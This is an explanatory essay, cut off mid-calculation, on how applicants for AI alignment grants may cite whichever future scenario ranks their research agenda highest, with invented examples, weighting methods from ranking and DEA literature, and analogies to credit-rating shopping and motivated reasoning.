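# Scenario shopping by grant applicants when alignment research is ranked by scenario

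## What a conditional ranking is and how an applicant can exploit it

AI alignment research is technical work meant to stop AI systems from pursuing goals that their builders and users never intended. Funders have to choose between projects with little in common, such as reading the internal workings of a model, building monitors that watch AI agents as they act, and working out a mathematical theory of what an agent is. Which should come first depends partly on when powerful AI arrives and what goes wrong when it does, and nobody knows either. A funder can respond by making a conditional ranking, which means ranking the work several times, once for each scenario that seems worth planning for. The funder then doesn't have to rely on a single forecast, but an applicant may choose the scenario in which their own work ranks highest.

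Nobody appears to have studied how often applicants for alignment grants shop for scenarios. The available sources are scattered posts and research notes in which people in the field argue over which work suits which future, a large funder's call for proposals, and a survey of experts. These show that applicants could shop for scenarios, but not how many do.

An agenda is a line of alignment research that competes for money, such as interpretability (the study of a model's internals) or the monitoring of AI agents. The boundaries between agendas are loose. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts a year of published work into about 70 agendas and notes that what unites an agenda may be a shared method, a shared aim or only a social circle.

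A timeline is an assumption about when AI of a stated capability will arrive. The capability must be stated because two people who both expect "advanced AI by 2030" may have quite different systems in mind. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, Forethought, 2026) compares three timelines, in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

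A threat model is an account of how AI would cause serious harm. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah splits it into a development model, which explains how people get to powerful AI, and a risk model, which explains how that AI then leads to catastrophe. Shah also thought the field had no compelling examples of either yet. If that is still roughly right, a funder who wants to list threat models has no agreed catalogue to copy.

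A scenario is a timeline, a threat model, or both, that the funder assumes to be true when ranking research agendas. "Advanced AI by 2029" is a scenario, and so is "the main danger is deceptive models", meaning models that hide their aims from the people testing them. A conditional ranking orders the agendas separately for each scenario. To combine these rankings into one overall list, the funder also has to judge how likely each scenario is and how much good extra work could do if it came true (the scenario's leverage).

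Scenario shopping is citing a scenario because it ranks one's own agenda highly, and not because one thinks it likely or important.

### Why the order changes with the scenario

The simplest reason a ranking changes with the scenario is that some work takes longer than other work to become useful. Delaney (2026) gives examples from across AI safety in *What timelines to act on*. Governance work inside AI developers can matter even if powerful AI arrives very soon. Building a career and growing the field suit medium or long timelines, because people need years to become influential. Policy work aimed at the US government matters on nearly every timeline, while policy work in China and the middle powers matters more on longer ones.

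Delaney then gives reasons to favour short timelines and reasons to favour long ones. Short timelines are more neglected, since fewer people will have had a chance to contribute by the time AI arrives. They are also easier to plan for, because the world will look more like today's. A person who prepares for an early arrival can switch to slower plans if AI doesn't come early, whereas the opposite switch is much harder. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely overall may also conclude that most of the danger lies in unusually early arrivals. One reason to favour long timelines is that some work has to happen in sequence, however much money is spent on it. Another is that many people in the field are junior and will have more influence later. Finally, a person who is very pessimistic may reason that if humanity survives, it probably had a long time to prepare, so slow futures are the ones worth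 investing in.

Delaney leans slightly towards shorter timelines and suggests working to about the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one gives powerful AI a 30% chance of having arrived. Delaney's caveats matter more for a funder. In theory, Delaney writes, people should weigh the effects of their actions across all timelines by likelihood, and people with the same forecast should still specialise in different timelines if their positions differ. An applicant can therefore make a respectable argument for almost any timeline, and choosing an unlikely one is no sign of bad faith. A reader of the post proposed a grid with interventions as rows, timelines as columns, and a rough rating of high, medium or low in each cell. Sorting this grid by column would produce a conditional ranking.

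Most of Delaney's examples concern policy and careers. For technical agendas, the clearest contrast is in Vladimir_Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). Interpretability and AI control (methods for getting safe work out of a model that one does not trust) could plausibly be useful soon. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents and their decisions, may need decades of human effort. Vladimir_Nesov argues that a short timeline need not push agent foundations to the bottom of the list, because researchers could hand a half-finished theory to capable AI systems to complete, and the more humans have clarified by then, the better they can direct the AI.

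A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, disagreed. He estimated that short timelines make such work roughly ten times less useful, since every hour spent on deep theory is an hour lost to safety work on existing systems. He also asked whether the argument might be motivated reasoning by people already invested in theory. That is about as close as anyone in the field has come to voicing the worry about scenario shopping, though he offered no evidence about anyone's motives. His question also concerns a slightly different move, since Vladimir_Nesov accepts the unfavourable scenario and argues that the work should rank higher within it, while a scenario shopper accepts the ranking and picks a scenario in which the work already ranks higher.

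### An invented application

Suppose a funder publishes the ranking below and asks each applicant to name the scenario their project addresses. The funder, numbers and applicants are fictional.

| Agenda | Advanced AI by 2029 | Advanced AI after 2040 | Main danger is deceptive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI agents | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 3 | 3 | 1 |
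| Agent foundations | 4 | 1 | 4 |

A small group works on agent foundations. Its leader expects advanced AI around 2030 and would put the chance of arrival after 2040 at perhaps one in ten. She has no particular reason to think that work on the late scenario matters more. She reads the table, sees her agenda ranked last in two scenarios and first in one, and writes: "Our project addresses the scenario in which advanced AI arrives after 2040. Under this scenario the funder's own ranking places agent foundations first." She adds two paragraphs on why deep theory needs time.

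Everything the applicant has written is true, but she has left out that she thinks the scenario is improbable, and nobody asked her how likely it was. This is scenario shopping because she chose the scenario to suit her group's work. If her group had worked on monitoring, she would have written about 2029 with the same conviction.

The other applicants can use the table too. The monitoring group cites 2029 and the interpretability group cites deceptive models, so the reviewer now has three proposals, each ranked first in a scenario that the funder chose to list. The ranking no longer helps the reviewer choose between them. The group that builds dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model could, say, help to make a weapon) has the weakest claim to make, because its agenda ranks second in every column. But that agenda is robust, meaning that it does fairly well whatever happens,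 and a funder who is unsure about the future might well want to support it first.

A reviewer can sometimes reject a scenario as implausible, but the field has no settled view on many of the questions that define scenarios. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for how a single national or international AI project should run, notes that there is little scientific consensus on how hard alignment is, and cites Anthropic's statement that the difficulty could lie anywhere from very easy to impossible. A reviewer who rejects a scenario because of how hard it assumes alignment to be is replacing the applicant's opinion with their own.

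### Applicants and advocates

The applicant takes the funder's list of scenarios as given and cites one. An advocate, who may be the same person, works before any proposals arrive and tries to influence which scenarios the funder lists, how the funder words them, and where one ends and the next begins. In the invented call, agent foundations ranks first in the "after 2040" column and last in every other, so an advocate who got that column added would have done more for the agenda than any applicant could.

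Advocates of a research agenda have ordinary, legitimate ways to influence a funder's call for proposals. When Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, posted the guide to its 2025 call on the Alignment Forum, it invited readers to comment on its priorities within and across research areas. A page on Coefficient Giving placements through MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, lists drafting a section of a future call among the tasks a fellow may take on. This usually involves collecting views from many people outside the organisation. Funders would write worse calls if they consulted nobody, but the people with the most to say about an agenda tend to be those who work on it.

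Others openly use timelines to advocate for particular work. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that much current safety work is most useful if powerful AI is more than 15 years away, although forecasts put the chance of its arriving within five to ten years at between 25% and 75%. It therefore calls for more money for non-technical work suited to short timelines, such as demonstrations for decision-makers and public campaigning. Unlike the fictional application above, the post gives a probability that readers can dispute, though the range is wide.

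### How close existing documents come

No major alignment funder seems to have published a full conditional ranking. The closest recent call is Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which offered roughly $40 million over five months and closed that April. It listed 21 research areas, of which the funder starred eight as favourites, marked three with a dagger to warn of a higher bar, and left ten unmarked. The funder said the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew well and was not an objective ranking of importance.

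Alongside the areas, Open Philanthropy described two scenarios that shaped its choices. In one, AI agents of near-human ability take over most of knowledge workers' tasks within a few years and may pick up goals that conflict with those of their users. In the other, AI far exceeds human ability, and many of the techniques that worked earlier fail because they relied on the AI being unable to outwit its overseers. Open Philanthropy called these scenarios "motivations" and said it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to them. It did not give either scenario a probability or a share of the budget.

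The call had scenarios and a rough ranking, but the ranking did not depend on the scenario. It used one set of stars, whereas a conditional ranking would have had a set for each motivation. An applicant could still choose which motivation to write about. Monitoring fits near-human agents most naturally, while the theory of how trained models generalise fits superintelligence. Because the call gave the two scenarios no weights, applicants in either area did not have to argue that their chosen future deserved the money more than the other.

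In a footnote to the call, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that fundamental research often takes years or decades to produce practical results, but explained why it might pay off anyway. AI might take many years to become dangerously capable, or society might decide to slow it down. If neither happens and progress stays fast, AI assistants might finish the research. Each of these arguments is reasonable, but together they cover almost every future, so an applicant with a slow project could cite whichever sounded best.

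The dagger works differently, because an applicant cannot address the reasons for it by choosing another scenario. In the companion guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy explained that it set a high bar for foundational work on the nature of agency and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence because both looked promising in the abstract but had made too little headway, and because it doubted its ability to tell good proposals from bad. However, it also offered to fund people to identify and discuss a neglected threat model, so a grantee's work could change the scenarios in a later call.

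The other document is a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, grouped into 20 categories, and 53 responded. Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. The importance score measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability score measured how strongly they agreed that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's "promise" was its average importance score multiplied by its average tractability score, with a maximum of 25.

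That produces a single ranking, but one that assumes $10 million in funding and a two-year wait for results. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this framing disadvantages work that cannot deliver in that time. For example, access control for AI models, a branch of security engineering, scored 4.75 for importance, slightly above the 4.67 for evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but it scored 2.75 for tractability against 4.33. Multiplying importance by tractability gives about 13.1 for access control and 20.2 for the evaluations, which puts the evaluations second on the whole list and access control far from the top.

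The survey rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable on this scale, and its recommendations put larger security projects into a separate two-to-five-year programme. This partly resembles a ranking by scenario, but the horizon describes how long the funder can wait, not when AI arrives. One of the eight areas, the study of how language models reason internally, also ranked twelfth for promise. A researcher in that area could cite either finding, depending on how soon the funder wanted results.

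O'Brien and colleagues invited mainly the first authors on key papers in each area. Respondents chose which categories to rate and were encouraged to stay within their expertise. This is a sensible way to get informed answers, but it means that many of the scores probably came from people with a stake in the result. Some scores also rest on very few people. The top-ranked area, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, got its perfect 5 for importance from three respondents. If one of them had given it a neutral 3, its promise score would have dropped from 21.25 to about 18.4, and it would have ranked sixth.

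None of this proves that anyone shopped, in the survey or in Open Philanthropy's call. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area as both important and tractable, which one would expect whether people were promoting their own fields or had chosen fields they believe in. The answers were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents had favoured their own areas. They suggest asking respondents for their field in a future round and including it in the analysis.

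## Calculating how much a favourable scenario can change a rank

A table of ranks shows which agenda leads in each scenario, but not by how much. In the invented call for proposals, agent foundations ranked first only if AI arrived after 2040. The ranks don't show how likely the funder would have to consider a late arrival for agent foundations to come first overall. The funder needs scores to work that out, and can also use them to calculate, before the call opens, how much an applicant could gain by choosing the scenario.

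Nobody appears to have published this calculation for a real alignment funding call. The scores here are fictional, and the methods come from statistics, finance and the study of country and university rankings.

Suppose a second fictional funder asks reviewers to score four agendas from 0 to 10 under each of three timelines. Each score reflects how much good an extra grant would do if AI arrived on that timeline. "Theory" means agent foundations and similar work, and "evaluations" means dangerous-capability evaluations.

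| Agenda | Short | Medium | Long | Average | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 9 | 5 | 2 | 5.33 | 9 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6.00 | 8 |
| Theory | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4.67 | 9 |
| Evaluations | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6.33 | 7 |

If the three timelines count equally, evaluations rank first with an average score of 6.33 and theory ranks last. If each applicant cites their best timeline, monitoring and theory tie for first with 9, interpretability gets 8, and evaluations drop to last with 7. Theory gains 4.33 points from the change, while evaluations gain 0.67. Applicants gain more from choosing a timeline when their agenda's scores are more uneven across timelines.

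### The weighted score

To combine the columns, the funder gives each scenario a weight and adds up the weighted scores:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are an agenda's scores on the short, medium and long timelines, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the scenario weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. Equal weights are only a starting point, since a real funder would set the weights from its views on each scenario's likelihood and leverage.

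Builders of country rankings use the same formula. Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues (2008), in *'Benefit of the doubt' composite indicators*, warn that the order depends on how the analyst rescales the raw scores as well as on the weights. This also happens in the invented table. Suppose the funder rescales each column so that the best agenda gets 1 and the worst gets 0, a common first step. With equal weights, interpretability now comes first, averaging 0.649 to evaluations' 0.643, although no reviewer has changed a score. A funder should therefore settle on a scale before calculating anything else.

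On the original scale, evaluations cannot come last if the same weights apply to every agenda. Monitoring can beat evaluations only if the short timeline weighs at least one and a half times as much as the long one, and theory can do so only if the long one outweighs the short one by at least the same factor. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one of the two agendas always scores below evaluations. Yet when every applicant cites a favourite timeline, evaluations do come last, an order that the funder could not have reached under any belief about timelines.

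### Break-even weights

An agenda's break-even weight is the smallest weight on a scenario at which the agenda ranks first overall. To calculate it, the funder has to decide how to distribute the remaining weight. The simplest rule is to split it equally among the other scenarios.

Take monitoring, which does best on the short timeline. If that timeline has weight w, the other two have (1 − w)/2 each. The scores are then:

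Monitoring: 9w + (5 + 2)(1 − w)/2 = 3.5 + 5.5w

Evaluations: 7w + (7 + 5)(1 − w)/2 = 6 + w

The two are equal when 4.5w = 2.5, which gives w = 5/9, or about 0.56. Monitoring already ranks above interpretability and theory at that weight, so 5/9 is its break-even weight. The same steps give the other two break-even weights.

| Agenda | Best timeline | Its score at weight w | Last rival it overtakes | Break-even weight |
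|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Short | 3.5 + 5.5w | Evaluations, at 6 + w | 5/9 (0.56) |
| Interpretability | Medium | 5 + 3w | Evaluations, at 6 + w | 1/2 (0.50) |
| Theory | Long | 2.5 + 6.5w | Interpretability, at 6 | 7/13 (0.54) |

The three break-even weights add up to about 1.59, but the funder's weights can total only 1, so the three claims to first place cannot all hold. Even the smallest two add up to 1.04, so a reviewer who accepts one applicant's case for first place on these terms implicitly rejects the other two.

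A break-even weight also shows how far an applicant's own beliefs are from the claim in the application. The leader of the agent foundations group in the earlier call put the chance of late arrival at about one in ten. If her work had the theory scores in this table, and the other two timelines split the remaining 90% equally, the long timeline would need about ten and a half times the leverage of each of the others to reach a weight of 7/13. She might believe it has that much leverage, but she would have to argue for it.

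The equal split matters more for some agendas than for others. However the funder divides the rest of the weight, monitoring's break-even weight stays between 0.50 and 0.60 and theory's between 0.54 and 0.60, but interpretability's can range from 0.21 to 0.75. Interpretability scores three points below evaluations on the short timeline and one point above them on each of the others, so it ranks above evaluations whenever the short timeline has less than a quarter of the weight. Someone promoting interpretability would do better to argue that AI won't arrive soon than to argue for the medium timeline in particular.

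Instead of choosing one set of weights, a funder can look at every possible set. If all sets count equally, evaluations come first in 33% of them, interpretability in 28%, monitoring in 20% and theory in 19%. This shows that evaluations' lead under equal weights is fairly fragile. The percentages aren't probabilities that an agenda is best, because some sets of weights are far more reasonable than others.

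### Why a longer list of scenarios invites more shopping

Every applicant gets another chance at a high score each time a funder adds a scenario. Suppose an agenda's score in each scenario is an independent draw from a normal distribution. An applicant who is assigned a scenario at random can expect an average score. With the same research, an applicant who picks the best of three scenarios can expect to score about 0.85 standard deviations above average. The figure rises to 1.16 with five scenarios and 1.54 with ten.

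For n scenarios, the expected highest score is

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. For x to be the highest score, one of the n draws has to land there and the other n − 1 have to fall below it.

Real scores are rarely independent, because a strong agenda tends to do well in several scenarios. Suppose every pair of scenarios has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 when the scores are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. Each score is then √ρ·Z + √(1 − ρ)·e, where Z is the agenda's general strength and e is the part specific to the scenario. The applicant cannot change Z by choosing a scenario, so the expected gain from choosing is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the scores were independent.

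| Number of scenarios | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 |

Citing favourable scenarios harms the ranking mainly when some agendas gain more than others. For example, a generalist agenda's scores might have a standard deviation of 1 point across scenarios, while a specialist agenda's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points but average 2 points lower. If applicants cite the best scenario for each agenda from a list of three, the specialist's expected gain is 1.7 points larger than the generalist's, which is not quite enough to close the 2-point gap. With a list of five, the difference is 2.3 points, and the specialist's expected score is higher. If an agenda's scores in different scenarios have a correlation of 0.5, a list of five is no longer enough to close the gap, but a list of ten is.

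The list of scenarios also grows quickly when a funder pairs timelines with threat models. Three of each make nine scenarios, and the best of nine independent scores is, on average, about 1.49 standard deviations above the mean. Scores for scenarios that share a timeline will usually be correlated, so the true gain should be smaller.

The invented table is a bad case because its short and long scores have a correlation of −0.97 across the four agendas, so agendas that do well on one timeline do badly on the other. A funder can check its own table for a strong negative correlation before publishing it. Scores on a ten-point scale don't follow a bell curve exactly, so these figures are a rough guide to how fast the problem grows, not a forecast for a particular call.

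### Scoring each agenda with its own best weights

Researchers who use data envelopment analysis deliberately rate each unit with the weights that give it the highest possible score. Economists and operations researchers developed the method to compare units such as schools or factories when nobody knows how much each input and output should count. When the units are countries and the scores are performance indicators, the method is called "benefit of the doubt".

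In the method described by Cherchye and colleagues, the analyst divides a country's weighted score by the highest weighted score that any country gets under the same weights, then searches for the weights that make this ratio as large as possible. A result of 1 means that no other country scores higher under those weights. If the result is below 1, at least one other country scores higher even under the weights most favourable to the country being assessed, so the choice of weights does not explain why it trails.

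The method is still in use. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) compares how efficiently organisations use AI tokens (the chunks of text that language models process). It uses the method as its main way of scoring, alongside a simple equal-weights score.

In the four-agenda example, this method gives every agenda a score of 1. Monitoring, interpretability and theory each reach it with all the weight on their best timeline, and evaluations reach it with equal weights. Evaluations, whose strength is balance, therefore do better than when applicants may cite only one scenario. But a funder can't use these scores to choose among the four agendas, only to rule out weaker ones. A fifth agenda that scored 6, 6 and 4 could reach 0.86 at most, because evaluations score higher on every timeline.

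*A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) calls unrestricted choice of weights problematic and recommends limits, such as a minimum weight for each indicator. If every timeline in the invented table must have at least 20% of the weight, monitoring, interpretability and theory can each still reach first place. If the minimum is 25%, however, none of them can beat evaluations, though interpretability can tie.

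The argument for benefit of the doubt doesn't apply to grants. Cherchye and colleagues argue that doing well on an indicator is some evidence that a country prioritises that policy area, and that countries can fairly be judged by their own priorities. But a research agenda's high score on long timelines is no evidence that AI will arrive late. Countries may legitimately have different priorities, while all applicants face the same unknown future.

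### Scoring each agenda with its rivals' weights

Users of data envelopment analysis have long known that letting each unit choose its own weights favours units that specialise. One remedy is cross-evaluation, in which the analyst scores each unit using every unit's best weights, then averages that unit's scores. Doyle and Green (1994), in *Efficiency and Cross-efficiency in DEA*, describe this as peer appraisal instead of self-appraisal.

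We can try this on the invented table by having applicants in monitoring, interpretability and theory each put all the weight on their agenda's best timeline, while applicants in evaluations weight all three timelines equally. For each set of weights, we give the leading agenda a score of 1 and express the other scores as fractions of the leader's.

| Agenda scored | Monitoring's weights | Interpretability's weights | Theory's weights | Evaluations' weights | Average |
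|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Interpretability | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Theory | 0.11 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Evaluations | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Evaluations are first again and theory is last, the same order as under equal weights, but the funder didn't have to choose any weights to get it.

Analysts can also use the table to find units that depend heavily on their own weights. *A methodology for cross-evaluation in DEA* (Appa, Argyris and Williams, 2006) describes a "maverick index", which is a unit's score under its own weights minus its average score, divided by its average score. In the invented example, theory has the highest index, at 0.70, followed by monitoring at 0.49, interpretability at 0.31 and evaluations at 0.25. Appa and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that a unit is probably using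 unrealistic weights. In a grant round, a high value would show only that an agenda is specialised, because a theorist who sincerely expects AI to arrive late would get the same 0.70 as one who was shopping for a favourable scenario.

Cross-evaluation also has a technical weakness, which Appa and colleagues examine at length. A unit often has many sets of weights that give it the same top score, and its rivals' scores depend on which set the analyst uses. Even with four agendas, switching to weights that are just as good for each agenda can put interpretability first with an average of 0.96, ahead of evaluations with 0.93. Analysts usually add a second rule to choose among the sets. *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR* (2025) describes an "aggressive" version, which picks the weights that are worst for the other units, and a "benevolent" version, which picks the weights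 that are best for them. Appa and colleagues point out that several sets of weights may satisfy even the second rule.

The closest precedent for grants is *A Methodology for Collective Evaluation and Selection of Industrial R&D Projects* (Oral, Kettani and Lang, 1991), which assessed research projects in Turkey's iron and steel industry by valuing each project from the viewpoint of the other projects. The method was designed to maximise agreement about which projects to drop, so that the organisations behind them would feel less resentment.

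That is a sensible aim when firms in one industry have to live with a joint decision. In an open call, it would let the number of applications determine the scenario weights. If four theory groups with identical scores, instead of one, applied to the fictional funder and each put all its weight on the long timeline, theory would rise from last place to first without any new evidence about when AI will arrive. Applicants would also be judging their rivals' work by scenarios they might have shopped for.

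### Setting the weights for everyone

An applicant who cites a scenario changes the weights for one proposal, while an advocate who persuades the funder to take a scenario more seriously changes them for every proposal. Researchers who study decisions with several criteria call the advocate's kind of influence "strategic weight manipulation".

In *Strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making*, Dong, Liu and colleagues consider a decision-maker who sets the weights dishonestly to get a preferred order. They define an option's "ranking range" as the best and worst ranks it can get under any set of weights. In the invented table, the ranking range for evaluations is first to third, and for each of the other agendas it is first to last.

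Changing the weights in a real ranking can move an item many places. Dong and colleagues took 50 universities from the Academic Ranking of World Universities, which scores them on six attributes such as Nobel prizes and published papers. By changing the weights, they could place one university anywhere from 1st to 47th, while another never left the top two. Promoting several universities at once was harder. They found no weights that would move the universities ranked 9th, 10th, 11th and 13th into 3rd, 4th, 5th and 6th.

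The pattern is similar in a ranking of countries. *Rank-optimal weighting* (Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz, 2016) analyses the OECD's Better Life Index, which lets website visitors set their own weights for 11 aspects of well-being. In the 2014 data, 19 of the 36 countries could come first under some set of weights. Poland rose from 26th to 1st if safety counted twice as much as education and nothing else counted. Mexico, weak on most measures but fairly good on life satisfaction, could climb from 35th to 7th. Chile, relatively weak on everything, could get no higher than 21st. Choosing the weights helps a candidate with uneven scores far more than one that is mediocre on every measure.

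Dong and colleagues also look for the smallest change in the weights that produces the desired order, which may be the most useful figure for a funder worried about advocates. Starting from equal weights in the invented table, an advocate for monitoring would have to persuade the funder to move 20 percentage points of weight from the long timeline to the short one. An advocate for theory would need a shift of about the same size. An advocate for interpretability would need to move just over 8 points away from the short timeline, which is well within the range of reasonable disagreement about when AI will arrive.

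When a panel sets the weights, the advocate has to persuade several people. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2019) study this case in *Multiple Attribute Strategic Weight Manipulation With Minimum Cost*. In their model, each decision-maker starts with a range of acceptable weights, and getting them to revise it has a cost. This resembles lobbying a grant committee more closely than the single-person version does, though in practice nobody knows the cost of changing a reviewer's mind about timelines.

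Dong and colleagues suggest the ordered weighted average as a defence. The funder sorts each agenda's scores from highest to lowest, then applies one weight to every agenda's best score, another to its second best, and so on. In simulations with random scores, ranking ranges were much narrower on average with this method than with ordinary weights.

This method is a poor fit for scenarios. Once the scores are sorted, the funder can no longer give a likely timeline more weight than an unlikely one. If all the weight goes on the best score, the result is the same as when each applicant cites a favourite scenario. In the invented table, evaluations can then come last, which cannot happen with ordinary weights. A funder that used this method would have to put a good part of the weight on each agenda's weaker scores.

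### Shopping for a credit rating

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a case from finance in which the candidate does the choosing. A company selling an asset, such as a mortgage-backed security, can get ratings from several agencies and publish only the most favourable. Every agency is honest and its ratings are right on average, but the published ratings are too high on average because the company has picked them and investors take them at face value.

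The company gains more from shopping when the agencies disagree more. Their ratings of a simple asset are nearly the same, so there is little reason to shop, but their ratings of a complex one vary more, and the best can be far from the average. More competition among agencies makes the problem worse because it gives the company more ratings to choose from. These are the two effects in the expected-maximum calculation, with agencies in place of scenarios. The model also shows that results can be biased even when every judge is fair, as every reviewer who scored the fictional funder's four agendas may have been.

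The comparison with credit ratings fails because an agenda's scores on short and long timelines measure different things. Credit ratings all estimate the quality of one asset, so an investor who saw every rating could average them and get closer to the truth. Theory's scores of 1 and 9 may both be correct, and their average means little until the funder has decided how much each timeline should count.

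The funder has an advantage over the investor because it has the whole table. A company can hide a bad rating from an investor, but an applicant who cites the long timeline cannot hide theory's score of 1 on the short timeline from the funder.

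## Distinguishing scenario shopping from a sincere bet on one scenario

A funder who has the whole table can see that an applicant has cited the timeline that best suits their agenda, but can't see why they chose it. The evidence on how to tell shoppers from sincere applicants comes from posts where alignment researchers argue with each other, an informal exercise with a puzzle game, and laboratory experiments in psychology, and none of it comes from observing grant applicants.

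### Why an honest applicant may cite only one scenario

An applicant can be right to plan around a scenario she thinks is probably false, and to write about little else, if it is the only one in which her project would change the outcome. Suppose the project makes no difference if alignment turns out to be easy, because others will solve the problem anyway, and none if alignment turns out to be nearly impossible. She gives a 20% chance to a scenario in between, where the project would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 percentage points, all of it from that scenario.

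The funder has to factor the scenario's 20% probability back in when comparing projects. A rival project that cuts the risk by 0.5 points in all three scenarios has an expected benefit of 0.5 points, so it is the better choice, even though it is only a quarter as good in the applicant's scenario. A sincere applicant can plan as if the scenario were true and still tell the funder how likely it is.

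People with the same forecast can also have good reasons to cite different scenarios. Forethought splits the value of work against AI takeover into two factors: how much the work lowers the chance of a takeover, and how good the future would be without one. It roughly estimates that this future would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than if this happened by 2027. Cutting the risk by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well achieve the larger cut on the 2027 timeline, but that funders probably can't, because large sums are hard to spend well in so little time. A researcher and a donor who agree about the odds might therefore cite different timelines without scenario shopping.

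A person's forecast can differ from their view of which periods matter most for planning. According to *Timelines to what*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI research will be automated by March 2031. Yet he has endorsed putting roughly 60% of "decision importance", meaning how much each period should count when people make plans, on 2033 and later. If Greenblatt applied for a grant and cited a date in the late 2030s, a reviewer who knew only his forecast might wrongly suspect him of scenario shopping.

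Researchers also choose their agendas to fit the future they expect. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, so experts' forecasts are probably biased toward early dates, perhaps by decades. This older page reasons from a simple model and doesn't follow individual careers, but the same thing should happen within alignment. A researcher who expects powerful AI by 2029 has little reason to begin a theory that will take thirty years, while one who expects it in 2050 has little reason to build monitors for this year's agents. When either applies for a grant, the scenario they believe in is already the one that favors their work.

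As a result, a favourable scenario tells a reviewer almost nothing about motive. Suppose 20% of applicants are shopping and always cite the scenario that favours them, while sincere applicants do so 90% of the time because they chose their field to match their beliefs. Among all the applicants who cite a favourable scenario, the share who are shopping is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.22

The reviewer started at 20% and has got to 22%.

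### Applicants who have persuaded themselves

Some applicants come to believe in a scenario because their work depends on it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews the research and distinguishes the wish to be correct from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. A person can have both wishes at once, and their reasoning becomes biased when the wish for a particular conclusion is stronger. The clearest triggers are threats to a person's identity, though money may be another. A researcher who has spent ten years on one agenda and needs a grant to continue has reason to feel both pressures.

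Hutmacher and colleagues also list three basic questions the field has not settled. One is how to tell whether a biased judgment came from motivation or from something else, such as different prior beliefs. If psychologists still struggle with this in studies they designed themselves, a reviewer with a short proposal and no access to the applicant's other opinions is unlikely to do better.

Seth Herd, who studied such biases for a US intelligence research programme before moving into alignment, applies this research to his own field in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*. He describes motivated reasoning as largely unconscious and finds that expertise doesn't usually reduce it. In simple laboratory tasks, people often favour agreeable evidence by roughly 10% when judging it, and some studies of memory show effects of a similar size. Herd thinks these effects roughly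 multiply in complicated reasoning. Three stages at 10% each would produce a bias of about 33% (1.1³), though nobody has measured this in people thinking about AI timelines.

Herd also points out that the bias can push people toward optimism or pessimism. They may want to look forward to a bright future, or be proud of their willingness to face a terrible one. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that applicants who choose the gloomier scenario are more honest.

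Applicants who have persuaded themselves that their scenario is likely aren't shopping, but they skew a ranking just as much as shoppers do. A funder that tries to judge sincerity will miss them, but one that checks the case for the scenario might catch both groups.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Ladish's answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute co-founder who has long argued that alignment is extremely hard, attacked the habit of betting on a convenient world in an essay posted on 1 April 2022. He imagined someone with a clever scheme who reasons that everyone will die anyway if its assumptions are false. The person concludes that all the expected value lies in worlds where the assumptions are true, so it makes sense to act as though they are. This is the same argument as the one for the 20% scenario, except that it assumes nothing can help in any other scenario.

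For a funder, Yudkowsky's most useful reply is that people don't stop at one improbable assumption. When they meet another unwelcome fact, they decide that they are doomed if it is true and assume that it isn't, usually without keeping count. He wrote that if expected value could ever justify risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person would get to make exactly one.

Suppose a proposal in agent foundations assumes that AI arrives late, that the theory proves to be the missing piece, and that AI developers adopt it. If each assumption has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is

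0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

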